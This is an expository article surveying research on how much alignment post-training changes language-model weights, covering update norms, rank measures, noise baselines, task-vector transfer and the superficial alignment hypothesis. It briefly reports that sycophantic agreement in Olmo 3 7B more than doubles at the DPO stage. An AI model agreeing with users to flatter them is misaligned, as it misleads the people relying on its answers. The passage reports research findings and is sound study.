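# How much alignment training changes a language model's weights, and what that shows about the depth of alignment

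## What counts as a small change to a model's weights

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are numbers adjusted during training. A mid-sized model has several billion of them. Pretraining on general text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Alignment training, part of what developers call post-training, turns the base model into a chat model that follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. Many developers publish the weights from before and after alignment training, so anyone can subtract one set from the other to measure the change.

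The change in weights from alignment training is often small by some measure, and researchers have interpreted this as evidence that alignment is superficial. That interpretation depends on what "small" means. The word has at least five meanings in this literature, and a change that is tiny in one sense can be as large as possible in another.

### From base model to chat model

The Allen Institute for AI released the data and checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) for every training stage of its Olmo 3 models, so researchers can study the whole sequence. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter base model that trained on 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and code, then on 100 billion tokens of selected higher-quality text, then on 50 billion tokens that included many long documents.

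Alignment training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model trains on prompts paired with example answers, still by predicting the next token, and learns to produce similar answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better, and raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, each answer receives a reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. The reward can come from a second model trained on human preferences. It can also come from a fixed program that checks, say, whether a maths answer is correct, as in the recipe that *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes.

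Post-training takes far less data than pretraining. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3 7B, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) lists about 2.3 million SFT examples, 200,000 preference pairs and 105,000 RL prompts. For the 32-billion-parameter model, Ettinger and colleagues spent about 47 days on the base model and nine on post-training, which included trying out learning rates and evaluating checkpoints.

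The order of the training stages differs between model families. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), Apertus 1.5 8B goes through RL, then DPO, then a final alignment stage, while the RL-Zero variant of Olmo 3 is trained with RL directly from the base model, without SFT. The stages also affect behaviour differently. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the rate at which Olmo 3 7B sycophantically agrees with users more than doubles at the DPO stage and stays high through RL. Anyone reporting a weight change therefore has to name the two checkpoints being compared.

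Base models have also sometimes already been trained on the kinds of data used in post-training. Olmo 3's developers put instruction data and reasoning traces into the later part of base training to prepare the model for post-training. Whatever the model learned from that material is already in the base weights, so subtracting them from the final weights doesn't measure it.

### Weight matrices and the update

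These models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and pass it through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the vector by weight matrices to extract information from it, then adds its result back to the vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this updated vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

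A layer has an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part. Attention moves information between tokens. The query and key matrices determine which tokens to draw on, the value matrix determines what to take from them, and the output matrix puts the result into the current token's vector. The MLP works on one token at a time. In most current models, a "gate" and an "up" matrix expand the vector into a longer list of intermediate values, and a "down" matrix converts that list back into a vector of the original length. Each layer therefore has seven matrices, for a total of 168 in the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B and 252 in Qwen3-8B. Studies of weight changes mostly measure these seven and often leave out the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back.

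For each matrix, the update is the difference

ΔW = W(chat) − W(base).

The update ΔW has the same shape as the base matrix W. Since (W + ΔW)x = Wx + ΔWx, a layer of the chat model outputs what the base matrix would output for the same input x, plus a correction ΔWx. The corrections accumulate because each layer of the chat model receives an input that earlier corrections have altered. Updates from successive training stages add, so the base-to-chat update is the sum of the SFT, DPO and RL updates.

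### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Much of the interest in these updates goes back to *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". Pretraining text contains forum quarrels, encyclopedia entries, advertisements and patient explanations, and on this view alignment training picks out the style of a helpful assistant from the many styles in that text.

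"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" also tested a corollary of its hypothesis, that a fairly small set of examples should be enough to align a model. Its model, LIMA, was a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned on 1,000 prompts and answers, about 750,000 tokens in all, with no RL or preference data. Human raters judged LIMA's answers to 300 test prompts equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and equal to or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%. LIMA was less reliable at refusing harmful or toxic requests, of which the training set held 13 examples. It responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent.

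The hypothesis as stated does not concern weights. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, spells out the inference that connects the two: if alignment mostly teaches a style, one might expect it to change the weights in a small, structured way. This assumes that selecting among existing abilities takes little information, and that little information should need little change. The second assumption is doubtful, because gradient descent moves any weight that affects the training loss, whether or not the task could have been learned without moving it. Zhou and colleagues themselves ran ordinary fine-tuning for 15 epochs (passes through the data), with nothing in the recipe to limit how many weights changed.

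Later work broadened both the evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis and its meaning. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of argument for it, based on how few examples a model needs, how few parameters have to be trained, and how much a good prompt can achieve without changing the weights at all. They also object that "knowledge", "capabilities" and "subdistribution of formats" have no precise definition, and propose restating the hypothesis in terms of the length of a program.

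### Norm, rank and singular values

The simplest measure of an update is its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing this by the Frobenius norm of the original matrix gives the relative size of the update. The norm measures how far the weights moved in total, but not the pattern of the movement.

Rank describes the pattern of the change. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows one can pick so that none is a linear combination of the others. In a matrix of rank 1, every row is a multiple of a single row, and every output lies along the same line. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix is "full rank" if its rank is 1,000, the maximum possible.

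A matrix's norm and rank can both be computed from its singular values. An update with the rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns the input (1, 1) into (3, 3), which points the same way and is three times as long. It leaves (1, −1) unchanged. Every other input is a combination of these two, so the update scales one direction by 3 and the other by 1. These factors are its singular values. In larger matrices, the output usually points in a different direction from the input, so *GRRR* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2026) treats each singular value as the strength of a route from an input pattern to an output pattern.

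The rank is the number of singular values above zero, which is two here. The squared singular values add up to the squared Frobenius norm. For this update, 9 + 1 = 10, which matches the sum of the squared entries, 4 + 1 + 1 + 4. Researchers call the squared singular values energy, so the stronger direction holds 90% of the update's energy.

If the rows are instead (1.51, 1.49) and (1.49, 1.51), the singular values are 3 and 0.02. The rank is still two, although almost all of the matrix's effect comes from one direction. Trained updates have this problem on a large scale. As Altaf notes, they are full rank in the strict sense, so researchers use several softer measures that give less weight to weak directions.

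### Five senses of "small"

An update can count as small because it has a low norm or a low rank, leaves most weights unchanged, or takes few bits to store if the recipient already has the base model. It can also count as small because training adjusted few parameters, as with a LoRA adapter, a trainable low-rank matrix added to a frozen weight matrix.

Counting the weights an update changes and measuring the update's rank can give opposite answers about which of two updates is smaller. In a weight matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, adding 0.001 to each entry on the diagonal changes only 0.1% of the million entries, but the update has full rank because none of its rows is a combination of the others. Adding 0.001 to every entry changes all of them, but the update has rank 1 because its rows are identical.

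Another update adds or subtracts 0.001 at random in each position. It has the same norm as the constant update and changes the same number of entries, but describing it takes far more bits, because it requires a record of a million separate signs instead of one short instruction.

| | 0.001 on the diagonal | 0.001 everywhere | +0.001 or −0.001 at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius norm | 0.032 | 1 | 1 |
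| Rank | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 (almost certainly) |
| Entries changed | 0.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Storage | one number and a rule | one number and a rule | about a million bits |
| Trainable numbers in the smallest LoRA adapter that can produce it | 2,000,000 | 2,000 | 2,000,000 |

The last row follows from how an adapter works. LoRA writes the update as a product of two thin matrices, here 1,000 by r and r by 1,000, so an adapter of rank r has 2,000 × r trainable numbers. At rank 8 that is 16,000 numbers instead of a million. The diagonal update has rank 1,000, so an adapter would need 2 million numbers, twice as many as the matrix has entries. But someone who knew in advance that only the diagonal mattered could train just those 1,000 entries. The number of trained parameters therefore depends on the training method, and one cannot determine it from the finished update.

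Real updates can also be small by one measure and large by another. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared checkpoints of Tülu 3 8B, an open chat model, from before and after its DPO stage. They found 81.4% of the weights unchanged, within a small tolerance for rounding, while the update matrices had on average 99.8% of the maximum rank. This resembles the diagonal update, which also changes relatively few entries but affects nearly all directions.

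The low rank of adapters likewise comes from the method. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports an experiment that trained the same matrices a rank-8 adapter would modify, with no limit on rank and everything else frozen. Across 18 models, the stable rank of the change, one of the softer measures of rank, was about 47. A rank-8 adapter's stable rank cannot exceed 8, so fine-tuning without the constraint changed the matrices in more directions than the adapter would have allowed.

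The size of a change can also be measured in bits. *Per-Axis Weight Deltas for Frequent Model Updates* (2025) describes a compressed update that turns the base model Llama-3.1-8B into its instruct version. The update is about 2.97 GB, 5.24 times smaller than the full checkpoint. That is a modest share of the model but still some 24 billion bits, so whether it counts as small depends on the comparison.

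### From small weights to shallow behaviour

In all these senses, "small" describes weights or the means of storing and training them, whereas "shallow" describes behaviour, such as how easily an aligned model's refusals can be removed, and has several meanings of its own. A small change to the weights does not imply a shallow change in behaviour, as the arithmetic of a single layer shows. The constant update above changes each weight by only 0.001. If the input is a vector of a thousand ones, the update adds 1 to every output, because each of the thousand entries contributes 0.001. If the entries of the input sum to zero, the same update adds nothing. The update's effect depends on how it lines up with the vectors that pass through the layer.

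Altaf tested this on whole models, using GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The base model, Qwen3-0.6B, solved 59.5% of them. The real post-training update turns it into the instruct model, which solved 64.5% with its own chat format. Adding a random update to the base model instead, with the same norm as the real one in each matrix, cut the score to between 4% and 6%, even when the singular values also matched exactly. Updates with the same norm and singular values can therefore have very different effects on a model.

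A weight change can also have almost no effect even when its norm is similar to that of a more effective change. *Not How Many, But Which* (2026) trained adapters on maths problems by RL, allowing only a chosen subset of the adapter's parameters to change. Training a random subset moved the weights about as far as training a better-chosen one, but the tokens that the model ranked as most likely stayed nearly the same as in the base model.

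The singular values of the full weight matrices are also a poor guide to how much post-training has changed a model's performance. Qi and colleagues compared them before and after post-training in 12 series of checkpoints and found them almost identical, with a cosine similarity above 0.9999 at every stage, even though many stages had raised scores on maths benchmarks. The researchers then deleted the part of each update that rescales existing connections between inputs and outputs, and kept the parts that connect inputs to different outputs. In 24 of the 25 stages with a gain of at least one point, the edited model stayed within 4.3 points of the fully trained one. The exception, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the much larger DeepSeek-R1, lost 20.3 points. The tests mostly covered mathematical reasoning, so they don't show whether refusals depend on the same parts of an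 update.

An argument from a small update to shallow alignment therefore needs a premise that connects the two. When the update is measured by its norm, Altaf's evidence rules out the obvious premise, that a small enough change cannot do much. The argument has a different problem when the update is measured by the number of trained parameters. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that experiments with a few examples or a prompt show only that superficial methods can align a model to a certain degree, and leave open how superficial alignment is. The same objection applies to adapters. If a rank-8 adapter turns a base model into a passable assistant, training a few parameters is enough to produce that behaviour, but the developer's own training may have changed the model a good deal more.

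## Comparing two checkpoints and measuring the size of the update

Measuring an update takes four steps: picking two checkpoints, checking that the second descends from the first, subtracting one set of weights from the other, and computing the relative size of each matrix's update. This takes little computation. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, compared pairs of up to 8 billion parameters on an ordinary processor in 22 to 56 seconds. The serious mistakes come from choosing the wrong pair of checkpoints.

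### Choosing the pair and checking its lineage

The two checkpoints must share an architecture, so that each matrix in one has a counterpart of the same shape in the other. That doesn't make them parent and child, and the subtraction runs just as smoothly on two unrelated models. The test for descent is the cosine similarity between the two sets of weights,

cos(A, B) = ⟨A, B⟩ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖),

where ⟨A, B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖A‖ is the Frobenius norm. If the weights come from different random starting points, positive and negative products nearly cancel. For two random matrices with a million entries each, the cosine is typically about 0.001 in size. Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and usually moves them only a little, so the cosine stays close to 1.

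Altaf needed this check for OLMo 2 1B, an earlier and smaller relative of Olmo 3. The parent of its SFT checkpoint was the last checkpoint of a mid-training run (a late phase of base training on selected data), which the developers had published only as a side branch of the repository, named stage2-ingredient3-step23852-tokens51B. Its cosine with the SFT model was 0.995. The main version of the released base model, the obvious candidate for the parent, had a cosine of 0.00 with the SFT model over all 112 matrices. Two sibling runs reached 0.991, so the cosine shows the family much more clearly than the exact parent. Altaf chose the third run over its siblings because it was the only one that went into the 1B model.

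The false pair would have looked like a real one on other measures. The difference between its two checkpoints had a stable rank of 0.077 times the maximum, compared with 0.080 for the real SFT update and 0.336 for a random matrix.

A high cosine is good evidence that one model descends from another, but a low one doesn't rule it out. Wang shuffled the 8,960 intermediate neurons in one MLP of Qwen2.5-1.5B by applying the same reordering to the rows of the gate and up matrices and the columns of the down matrix. The outputs stayed the same to within 0.00001, but the cosine with the instruct version fell from about 1 to 0.002. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't reorder neurons, but someone could do it to hide a model's origin.

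### Computing the relative size

For each matrix, the relative size is

d = ‖W(chat) − W(base)‖ / ‖W(base)‖.

Wang converts both checkpoints to 32-bit numbers before subtracting, which avoids adding a new rounding error to the ones already in the stored weights.

Studies combine the matrices in different ways. Altaf and Wang average the ratios of individual matrices, whereas *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) pools all the parameters in a layer and computes one ratio. Suppose one matrix has norm 100, another has norm 10, and training changes each by an update of norm 1. The average of the ratios is 5.5%, but the pooled ratio is 1.4%, because the large matrix dominates it. A reported size should therefore come with its averaging rule and a list of the matrices included.

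Relative size and cosine are connected. If the chat matrix's norm is s times the base matrix's, then

d² = 1 + s² − 2s · cos.

With s close to 1, a cosine of 0.995 gives a relative size of about 10%, which agrees with the 9.8% that Altaf measured for OLMo 2's SFT stage. Two unrelated matrices of equal norm give 141%. For any s, d is at least √(1 − cos²), so readers can use this bound to check published figures quickly.

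Relative size also depends on which weights a model uses to carry out a given computation. Wang multiplied the entries of a normalisation layer by random factors between 0.5 and 2 and divided the matching columns of the next matrices by the same factors, which leaves the model's computation unchanged. In one layer of each of three models, this raised the relative size of the attention update from 0.4–2% to 8–15%.

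### Sizes of released updates

Altaf found updates of 1–13% of the weights in seven pairs of base and chat models with up to 8 billion parameters. Wang found updates of 0.6–15.6% in eight pairs.

| Model | Change measured | Relative size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | base to chat | 0.6% | Wang |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | base to chat | 1.2% | Altaf |
| Qwen2.5-7B | base to chat | 1.5% | Wang |
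| Llama-3.1-8B | base to chat | 4.5% | Wang |
| Qwen3-8B | base to chat | 8.4% | Altaf |
| Qwen3-0.6B | base to chat | 12.7% | Altaf |
| Llama-3.2-1B | base to chat | 15.6% | Wang |
| OLMo 2 1B | base to SFT | 9.8% | Altaf |
| OLMo 2 1B | SFT to DPO | 0.4% | Altaf |
| OLMo 2 1B | DPO to RL | 0.3% | Altaf |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | base to code specialist | 92% | Altaf |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | base to maths specialist | 156% | Altaf |

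The specialist models were further pretrained at length on code or maths, and their updates are about as large as the original weights. The maths model is further from its base than an unrelated model of equal norm would be. Relative size alone therefore can't establish that one model descends from another, but the specialists' descent is still evident from their cosines of 0.20–0.60.

In OLMo 2, SFT accounts for nearly all of the change in the weights, and the DPO and RL updates are small enough for rounding to obscure part of them. But in variants of Qwen3-14B, *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found that RL changed the weights about as much as one version of SFT and slightly less than another.

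*Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (Qin, Abdelraheem et al., 2026) reports the absolute norms of weight updates, which are comparable only between models of the same shape. The instruct update has a norm of 23 for Qwen2.5-7B and 87 for the code-specialised version of that model. An RL update to a code model from the same family has a norm of only 0.68. Further pretraining moved the weights of Qwen2.5-7B by about 1,600 for code and 1,900 for maths, 70 and 82 times as far as its instruct training did. Among newer models, the norm is 42 for the update to Ministral 3 8B and 189 for the reasoning training of Qwen3-8B.

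Any single figure for the size of an update may be unreliable. Altaf reports 7.8% for Qwen2.5-0.5B and Wang reports 4.5%, perhaps partly because Wang's average includes normalisation layers. Wang also gives two values for Mistral-7B-v0.3, 0.6% in the main comparison and 1.6% in an appendix. For four code and maths specialists, Wang reports cosines of 0.52–0.75 but relative sizes mostly between 30% and 47%. In a single matrix, a cosine of 0.75 or lower means a relative size of at least 66%, so Altaf's larger figures for specialists are more plausible.

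Update size can vary more between one developer's releases than between models from different developers. Wang measured a chat update of 14% for Mistral 7B version 0.1 but only 0.6% for version 0.3, while Llama's stayed near 5% between Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The update was 61% for the first Gemma 2B and 4.9% for Gemma 2 2B. Because 61% is so far outside the usual range, researchers should check that the chat model was trained from that base checkpoint before attributing the difference to heavy post-training.

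Within a model, the MLP matrices tend to change more than the attention matrices. *Weight Patching* (2026) found this in three Llama models of 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters. *Param∆ for Direct Weight Mixing* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found larger update norms in the MLPs of Llama and Qwen models and inferred that the MLPs hold much of what a model learns in post-training. Norms alone are weak support for that inference, because MLP matrices are bigger. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, an up matrix has 5.4 times as many entries as a query matrix, so its update would have 2.3 times the norm if every weight changed by the same amount.

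### Why size does not predict effect

Altaf's experiment on Qwen3-0.6B separates the effect of an update's size from that of its direction. Random updates as large as the real one cut the base model's GSM8K score to 4–6%. Part of that drop came from rambling, since 29–59% of the damaged models' answers hit the length limit. But only 7–8% of the answers that finished were right, compared with 63% for the intact base model. Adding random noise of the same size to the chat model cut its score from 64.5% to 11.9%.

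The choice of test matters too. The base model's perplexity on held-out Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly it predicts the text, was 18.1. The random updates raised it to 33.1. The real update did more damage by this measure, raising it to 50.1, because a chat model no longer predicts plain text well.

A random update ΔW is harmful because it adds an error, ΔWx, to each layer's output. This error has a similar length for all inputs x of a given length, and its direction is unrelated to what the next layer can use. The errors then build up from layer to layer. Training instead selects changes to the outputs that lower the loss on the training data. A random update produces almost none of those changes, since its cosine with the trained update is close to zero.

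Random updates don't always do such damage. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, added a random vector of the same length as a real fine-tuning update to GPT-2 Large, and neither its perplexity nor its rate of toxic output changed. The relative size of the update probably explains the difference, because Qwen3-0.6B has the largest of Altaf's seven chat pairs. A trained change can still alter behaviour when a random change of the same length is too small to have a noticeable effect.

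A preference-training experiment without artificial noise also shows that updates of the same size can have different effects. Altaf trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with DPO on 10,000 preference pairs, then repeated the run with the preferred and rejected answers swapped in a random half of the pairs, which left no overall preference to learn. Both updates had a norm of 1.37. On new pairs, the first model favoured the better answer 65% of the time and the second 51%, which is about chance.

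The size of the update depends partly on how long training ran. In Altaf's runs on the same model, training on Python code moved the weights by 6.3 in about 680 optimiser steps and by 10.1 in about 1,820, which roughly fits distance growing with the square root of the number of steps. Training on instruction data moved them by 10.4, on Wikipedia text by 12.1, and on Wikipedia text with its words in random order by 12.3.

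Across Wang's eight model pairs, however, larger updates went with larger gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge (correlation 0.82). But the models also differ in architecture, training data and method, and Wang warns against drawing strong conclusions from eight data points. A large update may simply reflect more ambitious post-training.

There is also no single correct direction for the update, since many different directions in the weights can evidently produce related changes in what a model computes. Two of Altaf's SFT runs on Qwen2.5-0.5B, with different random seeds and data samples, produced updates with a cosine of only 0.19 between them. Qin and colleagues fine-tuned two related models on the same maths data and got updates with a cosine of 0.009. When they added each update to the same model, the changes in its internal representations were much more alike than the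 updates were.

### Adding, scaling and transferring updates

If an update's direction carries its effect, the update might also work outside the model that produced it. Ilharco and colleagues tested this idea under the name task arithmetic. They call the update a task vector, τ, and build new weights as

θ(new) = θ + λτ,

where θ stands for all the weights of a model and λ is a scaling factor. With λ = 1 and the original base model, this just gives back the fine-tuned model. A negative λ moves the weights the opposite way. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, which raised its rate of toxic output from 4.8% to 57%, and then subtracted the task vector from the original model. The rate fell to 0.8%, while perplexity on ordinary text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Adding the vectors of two image-classification tasks produced one model that kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy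 of two separate specialists.

*On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) partly explains why adding task vectors combines skills. Adding two task vectors to a model produces internal features that are approximately the sum of the features each vector produces alone. Why adding features should combine skills remains unclear.

*Chat Vector* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to alignment by subtracting the weights of the Llama 2 base model from those of its chat version. It then added the difference to a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 that had been trained further on Traditional Chinese text. The resulting model scored 7.03 out of 10 for instruction following, with GPT-4 as judge, against 6.13 for a model fine-tuned on about 80,000 Chinese examples. Safety behaviour also transferred. On prompts about insults, 13.5% of the resulting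 model's answers were unsafe, against 66% for the fine-tuned model, though it did slightly worse on physical harm.

The transfer was imperfect. A second Chinese model with the full chat vector answered only 20.9% of the safety prompts in Chinese, mostly reverting to English. Halving the vector restored the Chinese answers but raised the rate of unsafe answers about insults from 2.5% to 47.5%. Halving it caused no such increase when the model had first been fine-tuned on Chinese instructions.

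Capabilities can be less sensitive to the size of the update. Cao and colleagues added the Llama 3 chat update to the Llama 3.1 base models at strengths from 0.5 to 1.5, and most benchmark scores varied little across that range, peaking near 1. Altaf shrank the Qwen3-0.6B update to about three quarters of its strength, which raised the model's GSM8K score by 3.4 points. The same edit lowered accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, by 3.1 points, which was within the margin of error.

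At full strength, Cao and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter hybrid reached about 95% of the official Llama 3.1 chat model's average performance with no further training. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) tried the same transfer at 8 billion parameters in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*. The model's score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, rose from 36.4% to 83.3%, above the official chat model's 80.5%.

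Lin and colleagues also looked for the point where transfer fails. They took five checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo 2 7B, fine-tuned each on the same 220,000 maths examples, and swapped the updates. The fourth checkpoint's update raised the fifth's GSM8K score from 65.5% to 77.1%, slightly higher than fine-tuning the fifth directly did. The first checkpoint's update lowered the fifth's score to 19.6%. They say transfer works best when the two base models are linearly connected, meaning that the loss stays low along the straight line between their weights.

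The distance between the base models is a poor substitute for that condition. Qin and colleagues transferred updates to diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens in a flexible order instead of writing from left to right. One of these models, Dream-7B, was built from Qwen2.5-7B, and the conversion moved its weights 32 times as far as instruct training moved Qwen's. Adding Qwen's instruct update still raised Dream's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 20.8% to 40.2%, slightly above Dream's own instruct version. In a similar transfer, leaving out the MLP part of the update lowered the score by about ten points, while leaving out the attention part did not lower it. The much larger updates from further pretraining did not transfer, and adding the maths one at full strength lowered Dream's GSM8K score from 76.6% to zero.

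These transfers also help separate the effects of the base model and post-training. A weak base gains little from another checkpoint's update. Adding the last OLMo 2 checkpoint's update to the first gave a score of 11.9% on GSM8K, while fine-tuning that early checkpoint directly gave 45.1%. Between the two Llama versions, though, maths performance depended more on the update than on the base. In Lin and colleagues' tests on the MATH benchmark, the official 8-billion-parameter chat models scored 28.8% for Llama 3.0 and 50.3% for Llama 3.1. The newer base with the older update scored 29.9%, and the older base with the newer update scored 44.7%. Most of the difference between the two chat models on this test therefore came from post-training, which changed how well they solved problems as well as their style.

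## Measuring the rank of the update

If alignment training only selects a style, one might expect its update to have a low rank. Some researchers do describe these updates as low-rank, while others report that they have almost the highest rank possible. Both descriptions can be true of the same matrix because the researchers measure rank in different ways.

### Five measures of rank

Suppose an update has r singular values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σᵣ, where r is the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. Most measures start from each direction's share of the energy,

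pᵢ = σᵢ² / (σ₁² + … + σᵣ²).

The effective rank usually starts from shares of the singular values themselves,

qᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + … + σᵣ).

The table shows five measures for two matrices. The uneven matrix has one singular value of 10 and 99 singular values of 1, and the even matrix has 100 equal singular values.

| Measure | Formula | Uneven matrix | Even matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | number of σᵢ that are at least 0.01 σ₁ | 100 | 100 |
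| Effective rank | exp(−Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ) | 88 | 100 |
| 90% energy rank | smallest k with p₁ + … + pₖ ≥ 0.9 | 81 | 90 |
| Participation ratio | 1 / Σ pᵢ² | 3.9 | 100 |
| Stable rank | Σ σᵢ² / σ₁² = 1 / p₁ | 2.0 | 100 |

The uneven matrix has a total energy of 100 + 99 = 199, and its strongest direction holds just over half. Its stable rank is therefore 199/100, or about 2. Reaching 90% of the energy (179.1) takes the strong direction plus 80 weak ones. The threshold count includes every direction, since even the weak ones have a singular value of 1, well above 1% of 10. Readers will picture a change spread over the whole matrix if they see only the threshold count, or a change in two directions if they see only the stable rank.

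Three of the measures are closely related. Altaf points out that they belong to one family,

R(α) = (Σ pᵢ^α)^(1/(1−α)),

which counts the non-zero directions at α = 0, equals the participation ratio at α = 2 and approaches the stable rank as α grows. The larger α is, the more the strongest directions dominate the result. R(α) can never rise as α grows, whatever the matrix, so a stable rank below the threshold count says nothing by itself about training.

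The measured rank also depends on small differences in definition. Wu, Yang and colleagues note in *Timber* that one can compute effective rank from either the singular values or their squares. With squares, the uneven matrix has an effective rank of about 20 instead of 88. A threshold count likewise depends on the cutoff, and software often uses a tiny one set by the precision of the arithmetic. Qi and colleagues tried a cutoff of about one ten-millionth on the full weights of OLMo 2 7B. In some key matrices, post-training appeared to add as many as 1,439 directions, because that many tiny singular values had risen above the cutoff. With any cutoff of 0.001 or more, the count changed by at most 87.

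### Why published ranks seem to conflict

The best-known evidence for high rank comes from Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They trained all the weights of Llama 2 7B on code and on maths, and found that the updates had 10 to 100 times the rank of typical adapters, which mostly have ranks of 8 to 64. The rank kept growing during training. According to Altaf, they measured the 90% energy rank.

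Mukherjee and colleagues found even higher values for preference training and RL. Across four training algorithms, the updates to four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum rank. Rios, Dognin and colleagues (2025), in *Sparsity May Be All You Need*, also report that fully fine-tuning gemma-2b and mistral-7b generally doesn't produce low-rank updates. They infer that adapters work by limiting how much a model can learn from a small dataset, and that the low rank itself is not essential.

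Other researchers describe updates in nearly opposite terms. *Task Singular Vectors* (Gargiulo, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2025) calls the update matrices "often low-rank" and uses this to compress them. *LoRE-Merging* (Liu, Wu and colleagues) bases a method for combining models on the observation that updates often have a limited number of dominant singular values. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) describes the related hypothesis that fine-tuning updates have a low intrinsic rank, which may explain why adapters work.

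That hypothesis came from experiments on how few dimensions training needs, not how many it uses when unrestricted. Biderman and colleagues add that the tasks in those experiments were easier for current models than code and maths.

The choice of measure explains much of the remaining conflict. Mukherjee and colleagues and Qi and colleagues both measured two of the same RL updates. For the update that turns DeepSeekMath 7B's instruct version into its RL version, Mukherjee and colleagues report 99.4% of full rank, while Qi and colleagues report a stable rank of 18.3. For Eurus-2 7B, another maths model, the figures are 99.5% and 10.8. The matrices in models of this size have thousands of rows and columns, so these stable ranks are far below the maximum, even though the updates are nearly full rank.

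### Comparing an update with noise

A figure such as 97% of full rank means little without the value that the same measure gives for a matrix with no structure. Altaf therefore computes each measure twice, once on the update and once on random numbers in a matrix of the same shape. Dividing both results by r makes it possible to average over matrices of different shapes. The gap to noise is then

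1 − (mean for the update) / (mean for noise).

A gap of 0 means that the update looks like noise, and a gap near 1 means that it is far more concentrated. The noise value has to be computed for each shape. For a random matrix with m rows and n columns, the stable rank is close to

mn / (√m + √n)²,

which is a quarter of the maximum for a square matrix and about half for one with 4,864 rows and 896 columns.

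Altaf fine-tuned all the attention and MLP weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B on 10,000 instruction examples and compared the update with the difference between two random initialisations of the model. The values below are shares of the maximum rank, averaged over 168 matrices.

| Measure | SFT update | Noise | Gap to noise | Pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | 0.973 | 0.996 | 2% | 0.976 |
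| Effective rank | 0.816 | 0.928 | 12% | 0.846 |
| 90% energy rank | 0.541 | 0.716 | 24% | 0.590 |
| Participation ratio | 0.381 | 0.754 | 49% | 0.537 |
| Stable rank | 0.097 | 0.436 | 78% | 0.178 |

The gap ranges from 2% to 78% because the update has a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones. The strongest direction holds 4.2% of the energy, seven times the share held by the strongest direction in noise, but most of the energy is in the tail. In the query matrices, which have 896 rows and columns, the stable rank is about 29 for the update and 226 for noise. Without the strongest direction, the average stable rank is still lower for the update (0.126) than for noise (0.440), so a single outlying direction doesn't account for the result.

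Counting the singular values above a cutoff misses most of this concentration, and the cutoff is arbitrary. Raising it from 1% to 10% of the largest singular value widens the gap between the update and noise from 2% to 18%.

However, being more concentrated than noise doesn't show that alignment training did anything distinctive. The pretrained weights are also more concentrated than noise, although the SFT update has only about half their stable rank. Even the difference between two unrelated OLMo 2 checkpoints is more concentrated than noise, as the previous section described. Noise is still useful as the scale for reading a rank measure.

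### Ranks of released updates

Altaf repeated the comparison on thirteen released pairs of models with up to 8 billion parameters, using random matrices as noise. Every update had 91–99% of full rank by threshold count, but its stable rank was 1.6 to 27 times lower than that of noise. The table gives results for ten of the pairs, again as shares of the maximum rank.

| Update | Threshold count | Stable rank | Stable rank of noise |
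|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, base to chat | 0.990 | 0.280 | 0.434 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base to chat | 0.969 | 0.051 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, base to chat | 0.989 | 0.124 | 0.342 |
| Qwen3-8B, base to chat | 0.980 | 0.082 | 0.373 |
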